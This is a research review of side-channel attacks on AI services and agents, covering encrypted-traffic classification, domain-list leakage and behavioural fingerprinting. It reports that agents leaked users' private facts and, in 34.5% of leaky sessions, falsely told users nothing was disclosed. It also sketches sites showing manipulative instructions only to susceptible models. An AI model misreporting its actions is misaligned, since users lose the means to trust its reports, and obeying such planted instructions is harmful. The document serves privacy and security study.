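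In the researchers' tests, the observer knows which service the user is on and can use it too. The conversations came from two fields, each with ten topics. In the medical ones, a patient described symptoms and the model picked the most likely disease from a list. The legal ones concerned contract clauses. The researchers tested DeepSeek's chatbot and API, OpenAI's GPT-4o API, a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and two set-ups with a model they ran themselves. They left out the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer on their own websites, because those use padding and batching that leave an observer with only a few large packets.

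Naming the topic was easier, with accuracy between 73% and 98%, compared with 10% for guessing. For GPT-4o, the number of tokens that arrived together gave accuracy no better than chance, so the classifier had to rely on message sizes.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues counted a recovered text as successful if its similarity to the original, averaged over prompt and reply, was at least 50%. On average, 95% of the conversations met this threshold. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the texts were to begin with, so the table compares the original with the closest conversations that the system found in the observer's collection (before) and with the text it finally produced (after). The ranges cover the six set-ups, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

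| Text | Meaning, before | Meaning, after | Characters, before | Characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 0.94 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.60 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Medical replies | 0.86 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.32 | 0.33–0.85 |
| Legal prompts | 0.47 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Legal replies | 0.84 | 0.81–0.96 | 0.42 | 0.49–0.94 |

The medical prompts are a weak test of NetEcho's abilities. They follow a common format, so another patient's prompt already scores 0.94 for similarity in meaning, and the system barely improves on that. Prompts from two patients with different symptoms could score very high against each other. The paper does not test a randomly chosen medical prompt for comparison, which would show how much of the 0.94 comes from the format alone.

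The legal replies are much stronger evidence. When the language model that NetEcho uses to guess replies was given the true prompt but no traffic, its answers matched the real replies with a character score of only 0.42. With the traffic but not the prompt, NetEcho scored 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot and 0.86 for the chatbot built on GPT-4o. An eavesdropper with text that close to the original has in effect read much of the reply. The score was only 0.49 for the GPT-4o API, which groups its tokens.

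Legal prompts were harder to recover than legal replies because the observer has to infer the prompt from the reply. The recovered prompts had a final score for meaning between 0.54 and 0.58, close to the score of a reconstruction by Weiss and colleagues that confused mental focus with weight loss.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also ran a larger test with 80,000 conversations on 100 legal topics, some far more common than others. Topic accuracy was 92% for the chatbot built on GPT-4o and 80% for the API, and by the 50% standard the system recovered 98% and 88% of the conversations. So NetEcho can handle more than ten topics, provided the observer has a collection that covers the right subject. Recovery was worse for the 5% of conversations least like anything in the collection, though the average similarity stayed near 50%. All the conversations in this test were about contract clauses, whereas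 a real user might move from a contract to a recipe.

### Newer measurements

Providers have since replaced several of the models in these studies, and some have changed how they stream replies. No one appears to have published a 2026 retest of the commercial services covered in Whisper Leak or NetEcho, so the scores describe those services as they were in 2025 or earlier. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Carlini and Nasr found that each GPT-4 release they tested was more vulnerable to timing analysis than the one before, as OpenAI made its servers more efficient.

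Pouryousef and colleagues made the most recent measurements in 2026, testing ten open models on their own hardware. Their classifier used a mixture of signals to sort replies into six kinds of request with 67% accuracy. (The abstract gives a mean of 76.7%, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Accuracy was 55% using timing alone, 49% using packet sizes alone and 37% using only the total volume of the reply, compared with 17% for guessing. The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics, whose replies arrived at a similar pace.

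Timing identified the kind of request better than size did here, unlike in most of the Whisper Leak results. One possible reason is that the researchers ran the models and captured the traffic on the same server, which avoided most real network delays. Their results confirm that unprotected streams from more recent open models still reveal the kind of request, but they don't show how much an observer could learn from today's commercial services.

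### Pauses and concealed reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services withhold that text from the user. If a service streams the reasoning or a summary of it, the packets can leak information just as those of an ordinary reply can. If it sends nothing until the answer begins, the observer sees a pause.

The observer can estimate how much the model wrote from the length of a pause. If a model produces a token every 20 milliseconds, a pause of 40 seconds corresponds to about 2,000 tokens. The estimate is rough, though. GPT-4 Turbo produced easy text twice as fast as hard text, and a model that sped up in the same way could have written 4,000 tokens in that time. Part of the pause may also come from a busy server, a tool or a very long prompt rather than from reasoning.

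None of the studies above shows that a pause reveals what the hidden reasoning was about. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie came closest, but their results depended on a known task with a short list of possible answers that differed in length. Under the same conditions, an observer could perhaps learn something about hidden reasoning from a pause. For example, someone who knew that a model was working on one of two puzzles, and that one always took much longer, could probably tell from the pause which it was.

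Someone who wants to know whether an agent is considering deceiving its user has no such list. A long pause might mean that the agent was planning a deception, checking its arithmetic, or stuck on an ambiguous instruction. There is no evidence that deceptive reasoning has a characteristic length.

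## Recognising an agent's tools and task from encrypted traffic

A chatbot's reply is a single stream of text, while an agent's run is a series of such replies with tool calls in between. Each call adds a wait, and often a data transfer, that depends on the tool. An observer who learns little from any one reply may still recognise the agent's task from the order, spacing and size of the steps.

### Why tool use leaves a stronger pattern than chat

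Agents call tools often. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports that tool executions made up 84% of the logged events in a coding workload, with a median of ten tool calls per session. The chat service in the same study also used tools, but in much shorter loops.

Tools also differ in how long they take and how much they return. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, timed the tools inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while it ran open models on five sets of test tasks. These are the averages for one model, Gemma, on general assistant tasks:

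| Tool | Duration | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating work to a second agent | 322 seconds | 253 tokens |
| Fetching a web page | 30 seconds | 67 tokens |
| Running a command | 2 seconds | 410 tokens |

The steps also tend to come in a certain order. On coding and data-analysis tasks, the agents mostly read and searched at the start of a run and mostly edited files and ran commands by the end. On the general assistant tasks, the mix changed much less because the agents kept looking things up throughout.

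An observer outside the agent sees all this less clearly, because the wait for a tool is hard to separate from the wait for the model, and the same tool doesn't always take the same time. For example, fetching a web page took 30 seconds on average with Gemma's reasoning mode on and 4 seconds with it off.

Even so, the six traces that Zhang and colleagues recorded from commercial agents look quite different from one another. Four were described earlier: a web search, a diagram, an image and plain conversation. In the fifth, an agent wrote code and ran it on a remote machine, which produced a long exchange with many steps. In the sixth, an agent searched the scientific literature. Like the diagram-drawing agent, it called an outside service, but this service answered quickly, and the summary began at once, without the long silence seen in the diagram trace.

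### Telling fifty commercial agents apart

To test whether such patterns occur beyond hand-picked examples, Zhang and colleagues built a classifier called AgentPrint. They tested it on GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and share through OpenAI's store. They chose 50 of the most popular, excluding near-duplicates and any that used no tools. An automated browser sent each agent up to 150 different prompts while the researchers recorded its traffic. After discarding text-only conversations of under 500 characters, they kept 7,311 traces.

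AgentPrint cuts each trace into 1,800 equal slices of time. For slice $w_j$ and direction $d$ it records the number of packets and their total size:

$$N_d(j) = \sum_{i:\ t_i \in w_j,\ d_i = d} 1 \qquad\qquad B_d(j) = \sum_{i:\ t_i \in w_j,\ d_i = d} s_i$$

This turns every trace, long or short, into a grid of 7,200 numbers. A type of neural network common in image recognition then learns which patterns in the grid go with which label. The grid doesn't depend on the exact size of any single packet, which matters because providers often group tokens together and pad their messages.

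One test was to recognise which of five things an agent had done: call an outside service, analyse a file, generate an image, send the user to another website, or reply in plain text. The paper's main text gives an accuracy of 94.1% and a macro-F1 of 0.924, but its appendix gives a macro-F1 of 0.889 for what appears to be the same experiment. Most of the errors the researchers describe involved conversations that sent the user elsewhere, which AgentPrint sometimes confused with plain-text replies or calls to an outside service.

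The researchers left out web browsing because it often occurred with other behaviours. This made the test easier than real use, where an agent may search the web, read a file and run code in the same conversation.

The harder test was to identify which of 50 agents was in use. AgentPrint was right 86.7% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.866, compared with 2% for random guessing. That result relies on all of the user's browser traffic, including traffic with other companies' sites.

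| Traffic the observer records | F1, closed world | F1, open world |
|---|---|---|
| Only the connection to OpenAI | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All traffic during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |

Agents that used an unusual outside service, ran code or generated media were the easiest to recognise. AgentPrint tended to mix up general-purpose agents that mostly wrote text.

The researchers made the task harder by giving identical prompts to agents with similar functions and by keeping to a single question and answer where they could. But they also aimed the prompts at each agent's core function, and wrote them partly by asking the agent what users might request.

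The open-world result is weaker evidence than it seems from the small drop in F1, because only 428 traces, from 166 agents, were unfamiliar, or about one for every 17 familiar ones. OpenAI's store held more than 755,000 GPTs in October 2024. The 50 agents accounted for two-thirds of visits to the 500 most popular GPTs, so an observer wouldn't encounter all the others equally often. But anyone watching a typical ChatGPT user would also have to reject many ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

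In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) later adapted AgentPrint to four newer agents, including Codex, as a comparison for their own method. They used it to infer a broad category of private information behind a user's request. Its top guess was right 43% of the time on questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 16% of the time on longer conversations. These results give some reason to doubt that AgentPrint's original scores would carry over to other agents and targets. However, the study was not a replication, because the target was different, and the researchers warn that adapting a method can make it less effective.

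### From a list of agents to an occupation

Someone who regularly uses a medical agent may well work in medicine. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. They took descriptions of 923 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database, and had a language model judge which agents would help with which work activities. They used these judgements to score how closely a person's agents matched each of 11 broad job categories. They counted a prediction as correct if the right category was among the three with the highest scores.

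By this measure, the method was right for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models can help with a large share of the work. Accuracy fell to 58.9% across all 923 occupations. It was 69.1% for 49 real people.

None of these users produced any traffic. To simulate users, the researchers asked a language model to imagine a day in each job and choose the five most useful agents. Language models were therefore used both to generate the simulated users' habits and to interpret them, and the method may have scored well partly because both steps relied on similar associations between users and agents. The real participants were surveyed about which agents they would probably use at work. The researchers then added random errors to the answers to imitate an observer who identifies agents as accurately as AgentPrint does.

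The 69.1% is also only slightly better than a fixed guess. Of the 49 participants, 33 were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers, so an observer who named those three categories every time, without looking at any agents, would have been right 67.3% of the time. The same guess would have been right about 52% of the time for the simulated users in the first group, so the 73.9% there is a real improvement.

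The method's single best guess is more informative. It was right for 46.3% of the real participants, compared with 26.5% for always guessing "manager". Among the larger groups, accuracy ranged from about 90% for the six medical workers to 16% for the eight clerical and service workers. A list of agents reveals something about a person's job, but 49 people are too few to say how much.

### The benchmark's two sets of figures

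Pouryousef and colleagues published a larger benchmark in September 2026. One part contains 60,000 exchanges, in which ten models each answered 60 prompts 100 times. In the other part, teams of two to five agents worked on a range of tasks.

The researchers used only small, open models, which they ran on their own server. The chat models had between about 3 and 15 billion parameters, and every agent in the teams used Llama 3.2 3B. Leading commercial models are much larger and run on busy servers far from most users, so the benchmark shows what an observer can learn under quiet, controlled conditions.

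The abstract gives higher scores than the detailed results do, and a different number of team runs.

| | Guessing | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the model, out of ten | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Naming the kind of prompt, out of six | 17% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Naming a team's task, out of ten | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% |
| Number of team runs | | 2,838 | 3,970 |

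No experiment in the body of the paper produces the abstract's scores. The abstract also reports fewer runs, so it may describe an earlier version of the dataset. Other researchers, including Canale and Soulis, have already repeated the headline figure of 97.7%. The detailed results in the body are safer to rely on because the paper explains how the researchers obtained each one.

### Why bursts identify the model

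The 95.7% comes from a test on prompts the classifier had not seen in training, with one reply per model and prompt. The classifier used 168 statistics about each trace. To find out which mattered, Pouryousef and colleagues sorted them into six groups, then trained the classifier on each group alone and on everything except that group.

| Group of statistics | Accuracy with this group alone | Accuracy without it |
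|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Only removing the burst statistics reduced accuracy. The other groups largely repeat information already in the bursts. Total volume does poorly on its own because reply length depends heavily on the prompt. The burst statistics capture how the server splits a reply into separate transmissions, which varies less between prompts.

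The researchers also estimated the leakage in bits to get a measure that doesn't depend on one classifier. Picking out one of ten equally likely models takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. Burst sizes in the reply revealed an estimated 3.02 of these bits, and the gaps between packets revealed an estimated 1.68. By Fano's inequality, 3.02 bits would allow an accuracy of up to about 97%. A classifier that used only burst sizes reached 86.9%.

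Much of this leakage may come from one small detail. For each model, the smallest burst in a reply was exactly the same size in at least half of all replies, and the ten models had eight different sizes between them. Suppose that the size never varied for a given model, and that two pairs of models shared a size. An observer would then identify six of the models outright and have to choose between two candidates for the other four. The smallest burst alone would reveal

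$$3.32 - 0.4 \times 1 = 2.92 \text{ bits}.$$

The researchers suggest that the sizes reflect how the server streams or ends a reply, or extra records it sends with the text. If so, much of the fingerprint has little to do with how the model writes. A provider could perhaps remove that part by making the records the same length for every model.

Other results also suggest that the classifier recognises a model and its server together. Two of the models shared an underlying network, Qwen3-14B, but one had further training in science. The classifier still recognised them 100% and 96.7% of the time. The pair it confused most often had different architectures. To identify a commercial model, an observer would therefore probably need traces from the provider that serves it.

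Adding more candidates made the task only slightly harder. Accuracy was 98.5% with five models and 92.2% with twenty.

Changing the prompts had a much larger effect. In a separate test with ten models, the classifier's accuracy was 93.2% under normal conditions. Adding instructions before and after each prompt, without changing what it asked for, lowered accuracy to 69.5%. Changing the temperature lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. In each case the classifier had been trained on traffic recorded under the original settings, so an observer who also trained on the altered traffic might recover some of the lost accuracy. The test with added instructions covered only identifying the model, so it doesn't show whether they would also hide the kind of prompt or the task.

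When classifying prompts by kind, the researchers excluded the requests because their length reveals too much. The typical summarisation request was 1,388 bytes and the typical coding request 131, and a classifier given only the requests was right 52% of the time. The 60,000 exchanges used only ten different prompts of each kind, so the result is based on a narrower sample than the number of exchanges implies.

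### Recognising what a team of agents is working on

The team experiments most directly address the question of what an agent is doing. Pouryousef and colleagues used ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, bug fixing, clinical reasoning, bargaining and database work, with 15 tasks of each kind. They organised the teams either as a star, where a central planner hands out the work and combines the results, or as a graph, where every agent can talk directly to every other agent. The observer sees the traffic between the agents and their model, but not the messages between agents.

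The classifier identified the type of task correctly 85.3% of the time for graph teams and 86.0% for star teams. The most useful statistic for both team types was the size of the larger bursts of traffic that the agents sent to the model, which reflects the length of their prompts.

Six of the ten kinds of task came from six separate collections of questions, each of which may have its own format and typical length. The classifier could therefore have scored well by recognising the collection instead of the kind of task. In the chat experiment the researchers excluded requests for a similar reason, but here they kept them.

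They partly addressed this doubt by removing every statistic based on packet sizes or byte counts, which left the timing, the pauses, and the number and order of bursts. Accuracy at identifying the kind of task fell to 54.0% for graph teams and 58.7% for star teams, still more than five times the 10% expected from guessing. Timing still depends partly on length, though, because a model takes longer to read a long prompt and to write a long reply.

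An observer doesn't need to see the whole team. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% for graph teams and 78.0% for star teams. With traffic from up to four agents, it rose to 84.3% and 85.9%, almost the same as for the full team. Spreading a project over several networks may therefore do little to hide it.

The classifier performed much worse when the team was organised differently. It was right 83% of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of team, but 52% of the time when they trained it on star teams and tested it on graph teams, or the reverse.

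*Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the drop. The researchers gave teams of four agents the same model and tasks from the same source, and changed only how the agents coordinated. When the agents took turns, the median gap between calls to the model was 4.49 seconds. In a star, where several agents reviewed a proposal at the same time, the median was 0.40 milliseconds, although the average gap hardly changed. When all the agents exchanged messages with one another, the median was 236 milliseconds and the number of calls roughly doubled. The exact values won't apply elsewhere, because they come from a single machine, one type of task and a different agent framework from the benchmark's. But they show that how a team is organised can change the timing of its traffic even when the work stays the same.

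Developers can reorganise their agents at any time, and an outside observer may not know they have. The 85% to 86% figure applies to an observer who has trained on teams organised like the target. For other observers, 52% is the better guide, and even that comes from a test in which the model, the server and the ten kinds of task stayed the same.

### Which targets are within reach

The evidence is strongest for identity among the five things an observer might want to infer. AgentPrint could usually identify a commercial agent, and the benchmark's classifier could usually identify a model. Both needed a list of candidates and recordings of each one.

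The evidence on activity is more limited. AgentPrint attaches one label to a whole conversation, so it can reveal that an agent generated an image but not when. Single steps are harder to classify, and in tests on *ANT*, rare steps and steps that resemble each other remained difficult.

An observer can infer the class of task if the possible tasks are few and distinct and the observer knows how the agents work together. Recognising a specialised agent can also reveal the task, since people mostly use a contract-review agent, for example, to review contracts.

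Neither study tried to predict an agent's next step. Both classified finished runs, whereas a prediction has to work from an unfinished one.

The experiments didn't test for intention either. The closest they came was a category of adversarial requests in the benchmark's chat experiment. The classifier caught 71% of these, and 66% of its flags were correct. But one request in six was adversarial, and if only one in a thousand were, about 1% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. The category also describes what a user openly asked for, not the agent's own aims. In the team experiments, the labels recorded only the task the researchers had set, so the classifier had no examples of a team using contract analysis as cover for something else.

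## What an agent's visits to websites reveal

The sites an agent visits depend mostly on what someone has asked it to do, whereas packet sizes and delays also depend on its model, the server and the network. If a user asks about the signs of depression, a research agent will probably open pages from clinics and support groups, and an observer can guess the subject from the sites' names without a classifier.

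An observer near the user can see an agent's visits to websites only if the agent browses from the user's own connection rather than a vendor's servers. Some people run agents on their own machines to keep their requests private, but this lets their internet provider see which sites the agent visits.

### Guessing a request from a list of sites

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of a request an observer can reconstruct from such a list. The paper was first posted in August 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It covers research agents, which search the web, read many pages and write a report. These agents visit roughly 70 to 140 domains (site names such as wikipedia.org) per request. The main agent, GPT Researcher, averaged 65 to 78. The figure of about 140 comes from AutoGen,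 whose traces also contain ads and trackers.

Jeong and colleagues say the observer could be an internet provider, a VPN company, a web proxy, a corporate or government firewall, or a server that looks up site names. In their experiments, the observer sees which domains the agent visits, in what order, and the time and size of each transfer, but not the address or content of individual pages. To reconstruct a prompt, the researchers gave a language model the list of domains and five examples, each pairing a known prompt with the domains it had led to. They tested the method on 20 prompts from each of three public collections.

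According to the abstract, the method recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in prompts, which is not the same as recovering 73% of the prompts. The researchers split the true and reconstructed prompts into a goal, a kind of source and a topic, and had GPT-4 score how well they matched, from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.77 for the goal (such as comparing products), 0.735 for the kind of source (such as a health database), 0.64 for the level of detail and 0.52 for the topic.

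A reconstruction can therefore count as a success but miss important details. If the user asked for a comparison of Italian and Spanish visas for digital nomads, the researchers would accept a question about how work visas differ across southern Europe. The observer would know that the user was thinking of moving abroad for work, but not which countries they were considering.

The headline figure also comes from favourable conditions. On one of the three collections, the scores for goal and kind of source were only 0.585 and 0.615. Scores for lists from two other agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, ranged from 0.54 to 0.63.

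Because shared addresses can hide some domains from an observer, Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with only part of each list:

| Share of domains visible | Goal | Kind of source | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.335 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 |

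Losing 60% of the list of visited sites made almost no difference, presumably because many of the sites cover the same subject. A language model rated reports based on a tenth of the domains as highly as reports based on all of them, so an agent that visited far fewer sites could reveal less with little loss in report quality.

In the bottom row of the table, the reconstructions used only 2 percent of 70 domains, which is one or two sites, but scored 0.345 for the goal and 0.41 for the kind of source. An observer with almost no evidence would therefore score well above zero, so only part of the 0.77 in the top row reflects information from the full list.

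In this setting, the destinations of the agent's visits were much more informative than their timing, although the abstract mentions both. When the researchers added the time of each visit to the list, the score for the goal fell slightly, to 0.725, and the score for the topic stayed about the same. Adding full page addresses, which encryption normally hides from a network observer, raised the topic score from 0.52 to 0.62.

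All of this assumes the observer can read the domain names, not just the IP addresses the abstract mentions. A VPN would hide the list from the internet provider, though the VPN company could then see it.

Liang and colleagues later adapted the method to newer agents and measured how well it recovered broad groups of private information. Its F1 score was 0.73 on single questions from StackExchange but only 0.08 on longer conversations. The 0.73 and the earlier 73% measure different things, so the later result does not replicate the earlier one.

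Jeong and colleagues also tried to confuse the observer by running decoy requests alongside the real one. With five decoys, the observer's score for the goal fell from 0.77 to 0.565, and its score for the topic fell from 0.52 to 0.395. This defence helps modestly, but it makes the agent do several times the work.

### From requests to a profile of the user

Someone who watches an agent for a week can combine information from many requests. Jeong and colleagues simulated this with invented users, each described by 32 traits such as age, religion and employment. For each user, they picked five traits and had a language model write prompts that reflected them, with three to five prompts for each of seven days. They then asked another model to infer all 32 traits from the domains that AutoGen visited.

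According to the abstract, the method recovered up to 19 of the 32 traits, counting a trait as recovered if the inference scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth. For most users it recovered between 12 and 14, and with only three days of browsing it recovered between 6 and 10.

The traffic may have contributed little to some of the highest scores. The two highest were 0.98 for health insurance and 0.90 for veteran status. Most American adults have health insurance and aren't veterans, so if the invented users resembled the population, an observer could have scored well on both by always guessing the most common answer. The scores of 0.73 to 0.77 for marital status, sex, race and religion are harder to explain this way, but they also need to be compared with what such guessing would score.

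A network observer may be able to infer something about a user even without knowing the traffic's destinations. In *PersonaFingerprint* (Song, Wang and Martin, 2026), language models browsed ten popular websites while playing 15 characters, such as a bargain hunter or an impatient skimmer. A classifier that used only the lengths and timing of 1,000 consecutive packets identified the character about 84% of the time, against about 6% for guessing. The test included a category for characters outside the 15.

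This is consistent with the finding that timing added little to a list of domains, because the classifier was predicting something different. Song and colleagues wrote a pace and a style of browsing into each character's instructions, and both directly affect the flow of packets. The result is good evidence that traffic can reveal how someone has told an agent to browse, but weaker evidence about human users, who don't follow a script and may browse differently from one day to the next.

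### What an agent's choice tells the website

The operator of a website can see which pages and options an agent selects there. These choices may reveal what the agent knows about the user. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that visited two websites in a row. In one task, the agent checks a trade union's membership list for the user, then signs the user up for a community event. The event's site lets people register as individuals or through one of several organisations, including the union. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to other sites. Agents that had read the membership list still registered the user through the union in 90.3% of sessions.

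Across 100 such tasks and six models, agents picked the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of sessions. The sites had no hidden instructions and didn't ask for the information, and agents could always have completed the task by picking a general option.

Shahriar and colleagues ruled out several innocent explanations for the agents' choices. Agents that hadn't visited the first site chose the general option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that had. When the researchers changed the private fact, the agents' choices changed with it, so the agents weren't just favouring a familiar name. The choices were also reliable evidence of the private fact, because only 7.7% of the sessions ended in a wrong option or no recorded choice. When an agent that knew a private fact picked a specific option, the option therefore matched the fact at least 89% of the time.

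Most of these agents were probably trying to be helpful. A guide to the user's subscription plan looks more useful than a general help page, and an agent may not realise that opening the guide reveals the user's plan to the site. But ignorance can't explain every case, because in 18.1% of sessions the agent had written in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, and in 56.7% of those sessions it still gave the fact away.

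The agents also misled their users. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user in its final message that it had disclosed nothing personal. In one case, Claude opened the guide for the user's plan and then said it had used the plan's name only internally. The user would have had to check the site's access log to discover the leak.

The agents revealed the most about the user's job, subscription plans and account settings. They revealed much less about which bank or health provider the user had an account with. Their choices matched the user's bank or provider only about 3 percentage points more often than the choices of agents without that information. The websites were simple and made up for the test, so these rates may not hold on real ones.

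### When the site's operator designs the choices

The operator in *AgentTell* offers a fixed set of options and passively observes the agent's choices. Liang and colleagues studied an operator who adapts the options to the agent's earlier choices, narrowing down the user's request step by step.

They first compared six signals that an agent's requests could carry. In each trial, the operator had to work out which of four topics interested the agent, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy figures cover only trials in which the signal appeared.

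| Signal | Accuracy | Trials in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent opened | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| Whether it opened a link at all | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Number of requests | 73.5% | 90.2% |
| Order of requests | 67.9% | 94.1% |
| Amount of data | 62.4% | 41.5% |
| Delay between requests | 58.6% | 87.3% |

The agent's choice of link was the clearest signal. The amount of data was even less useful than its accuracy suggests because that signal appeared in fewer than half of the trials. The researchers designed each page so that the agent's interest would show up in one particular signal, so these results don't compare what ordinary traffic reveals. The 58.6% figure for delays measures how well they can reveal an agent's interest when the operator has designed the page for that purpose, and it provides little evidence about delays in an undisturbed run.

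Links also reveal less when the options are harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 50% with 16 distinct topics instead of four, and from 62% to 13% when the topics overlapped.

In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues tried to recover the key concepts in 500 StackExchange questions and got an average F1 of 0.89 across four agents and three models. They also inferred personal facts about 26 invented users in longer conversations, with an F1 of 0.80 when compared with the true facts.

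These averages leave out the cases where the operator got no usable sequence of choices, about 6% of the StackExchange questions and 17% of the conversation turns. Codex had an F1 of 0.97 without these failures, and 0.81 in a separate test with one model that counted each failure as zero. The researchers also arranged for the agents to come across the operator's site on pages they were likely to visit. The operator of an ordinary website would have to wait for agents to arrive, and a particular agent might never visit.

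Two controls show that the information came from the agents' choices, not just from the language model's own knowledge of plausible questions. When the researchers replaced each choice with a random one, the F1 for StackExchange questions dropped to 0.10. When they gave the model only the general subject area, the F1 was 0.13.

The researchers also tried to infer the user's "intent", by which they mean one of six kinds of question, such as asking for an explanation or a recommendation. They guessed correctly about 70% of the time on StackExchange. Knowing that someone wants a comparison of two immigration statuses doesn't reveal why they want it.

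### Hiding the choice

Four existing defences for agents lowered Liang and colleagues' F1 score by no more than 0.03. These defences check for malicious instructions, actions that don't fit the task, or private data in outgoing messages. An agent that opens a relevant link passes all these checks.

Liang and colleagues instead propose that the agent download everything a page links to and then choose on the user's machine. If it needs anything else, it mixes that request with random ones. The operator still sees requests for the pages the agent wanted, but can't easily tell them from the rest.

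This lowered the F1 to 0.39 for both StackExchange questions and user profiles. Recall on the questions only fell from 0.92 to 0.91, but precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29. The operator's reconstruction still contained most of the true concepts, along with many false ones. This makes the reconstruction hard to act on against one user, but it may still be useful to an operator who can follow up many weak leads.

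The agent had to fetch more than four times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as long. This also adds to the website's load, since it has to serve pages that nobody reads.

### Telling an agent from a person

A website's operator may also want to know what kind of visitor is making the choices. The network studies described earlier identified agents from encrypted traffic. A website can collect much more, including keystrokes, scrolling, mouse movements and browser details.

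In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agent products and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked, while the students' pointers travelled across the page. Some agents pasted whole passages of text, and the agents that typed left less than a hundredth of a second between keystrokes. A classifier using only such behaviour distinguished the students from the agents, and the agents from one another, with an F1 above 0.99.

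The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score was between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but many of those details reflect the machines the researchers used for testing, so an agent on someone else's computer might be harder to recognise.

As in the Whisper Leak study, the test was too small to measure a low false positive rate. Even if the classifier flagged none of the roughly 109 human sessions in the test set, its true false positive rate could be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, if agents made one visit in a hundred and the classifier caught them all, only about 27% of its flags would be correct.

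In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined on-page behaviour with connection details and the timing of requests. Their classifier distinguished six agents, human visitors and traditional web crawlers with 100% accuracy, and its F1 was above 0.60 after only three requests. However, they ran each agent just 30 times, with the same instructions and the same pages in the same order. Some of the distinguishing details, such as the preferred type of encryption, probably came from the computer the agent ran on rather than the agent.

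In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) also distinguished six agents from human visitors and from one another. Stealth modes, which are meant to help agents pass for people, often made them easier to detect. One agent's stealth traffic, for example, came from addresses that Google and Cloudflare had already flagged. But all the human visits in the study came from two laptops, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with the variety of real visitors.

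### Telling which model drives the agent

The same browsing software can run on different language models. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each model behaves distinctively on a website. The researchers ran 14 models with identical software on Wikipedia and Amazon, and a script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and the time between them.

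The study reports an F1 of up to 96% for identifying which model is visiting a website. The introduction describes this as an average across the 14 models, but in the detailed results it is the score for the most recognisable model on one of four sets of tasks. The lowest score for any model was 45%, compared with about 7% for guessing. Averaged over the four sets, the macro-F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after fifty and about 75% for complete visits. A model that needs only a few clicks may therefore leave before the website's operator can identify it.

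Timing was the strongest clue here, unlike in the study of research agents' domains. How long a model pauses before it acts reveals a lot about the model but little about the user's request. Adding random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate at first, but it regained most of the lost accuracy once the researchers retrained it on visits with those delays. It then relied more on where the agents clicked and which keys they used.

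The fingerprint depends on both the model and the browsing program it uses. A classifier trained on one program did little better than chance on another, but training on both brought the macro-F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

Lugoloobi and colleagues did not include human traffic. They assumed the operator already knew the visitor was an agent, so on a real site any mistakes in detecting agents would add to the errors in identifying the model. The classifier also had trouble detecting models that were not in its training data. For most models it did so somewhat better than chance, but the model it identified best after training on it was among the hardest to detect as new.

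### Targeting agents and tracing their operators

A website operator who knows which model is visiting can tailor an attack to it. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could show a manipulative instruction only to the model most likely to obey it. Other visitors, including anyone who audits the site with a different model, would see an ordinary page. A site could also feed false information to one company's agents, or run up their costs with confusing pages. The researchers tested only the identification step, not whether such attacks would work.

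Identification can also help a site enforce its rules. Kang and colleagues are concerned with agents that copy protected content without permission. Websites can publish a file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid, but visitors can ignore it, and they don't have to identify themselves. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots, only one of the seven agents failed to complete the tasks, and that agent openly identifies itself. A fingerprint could at least reveal which agent had ignored the rules.

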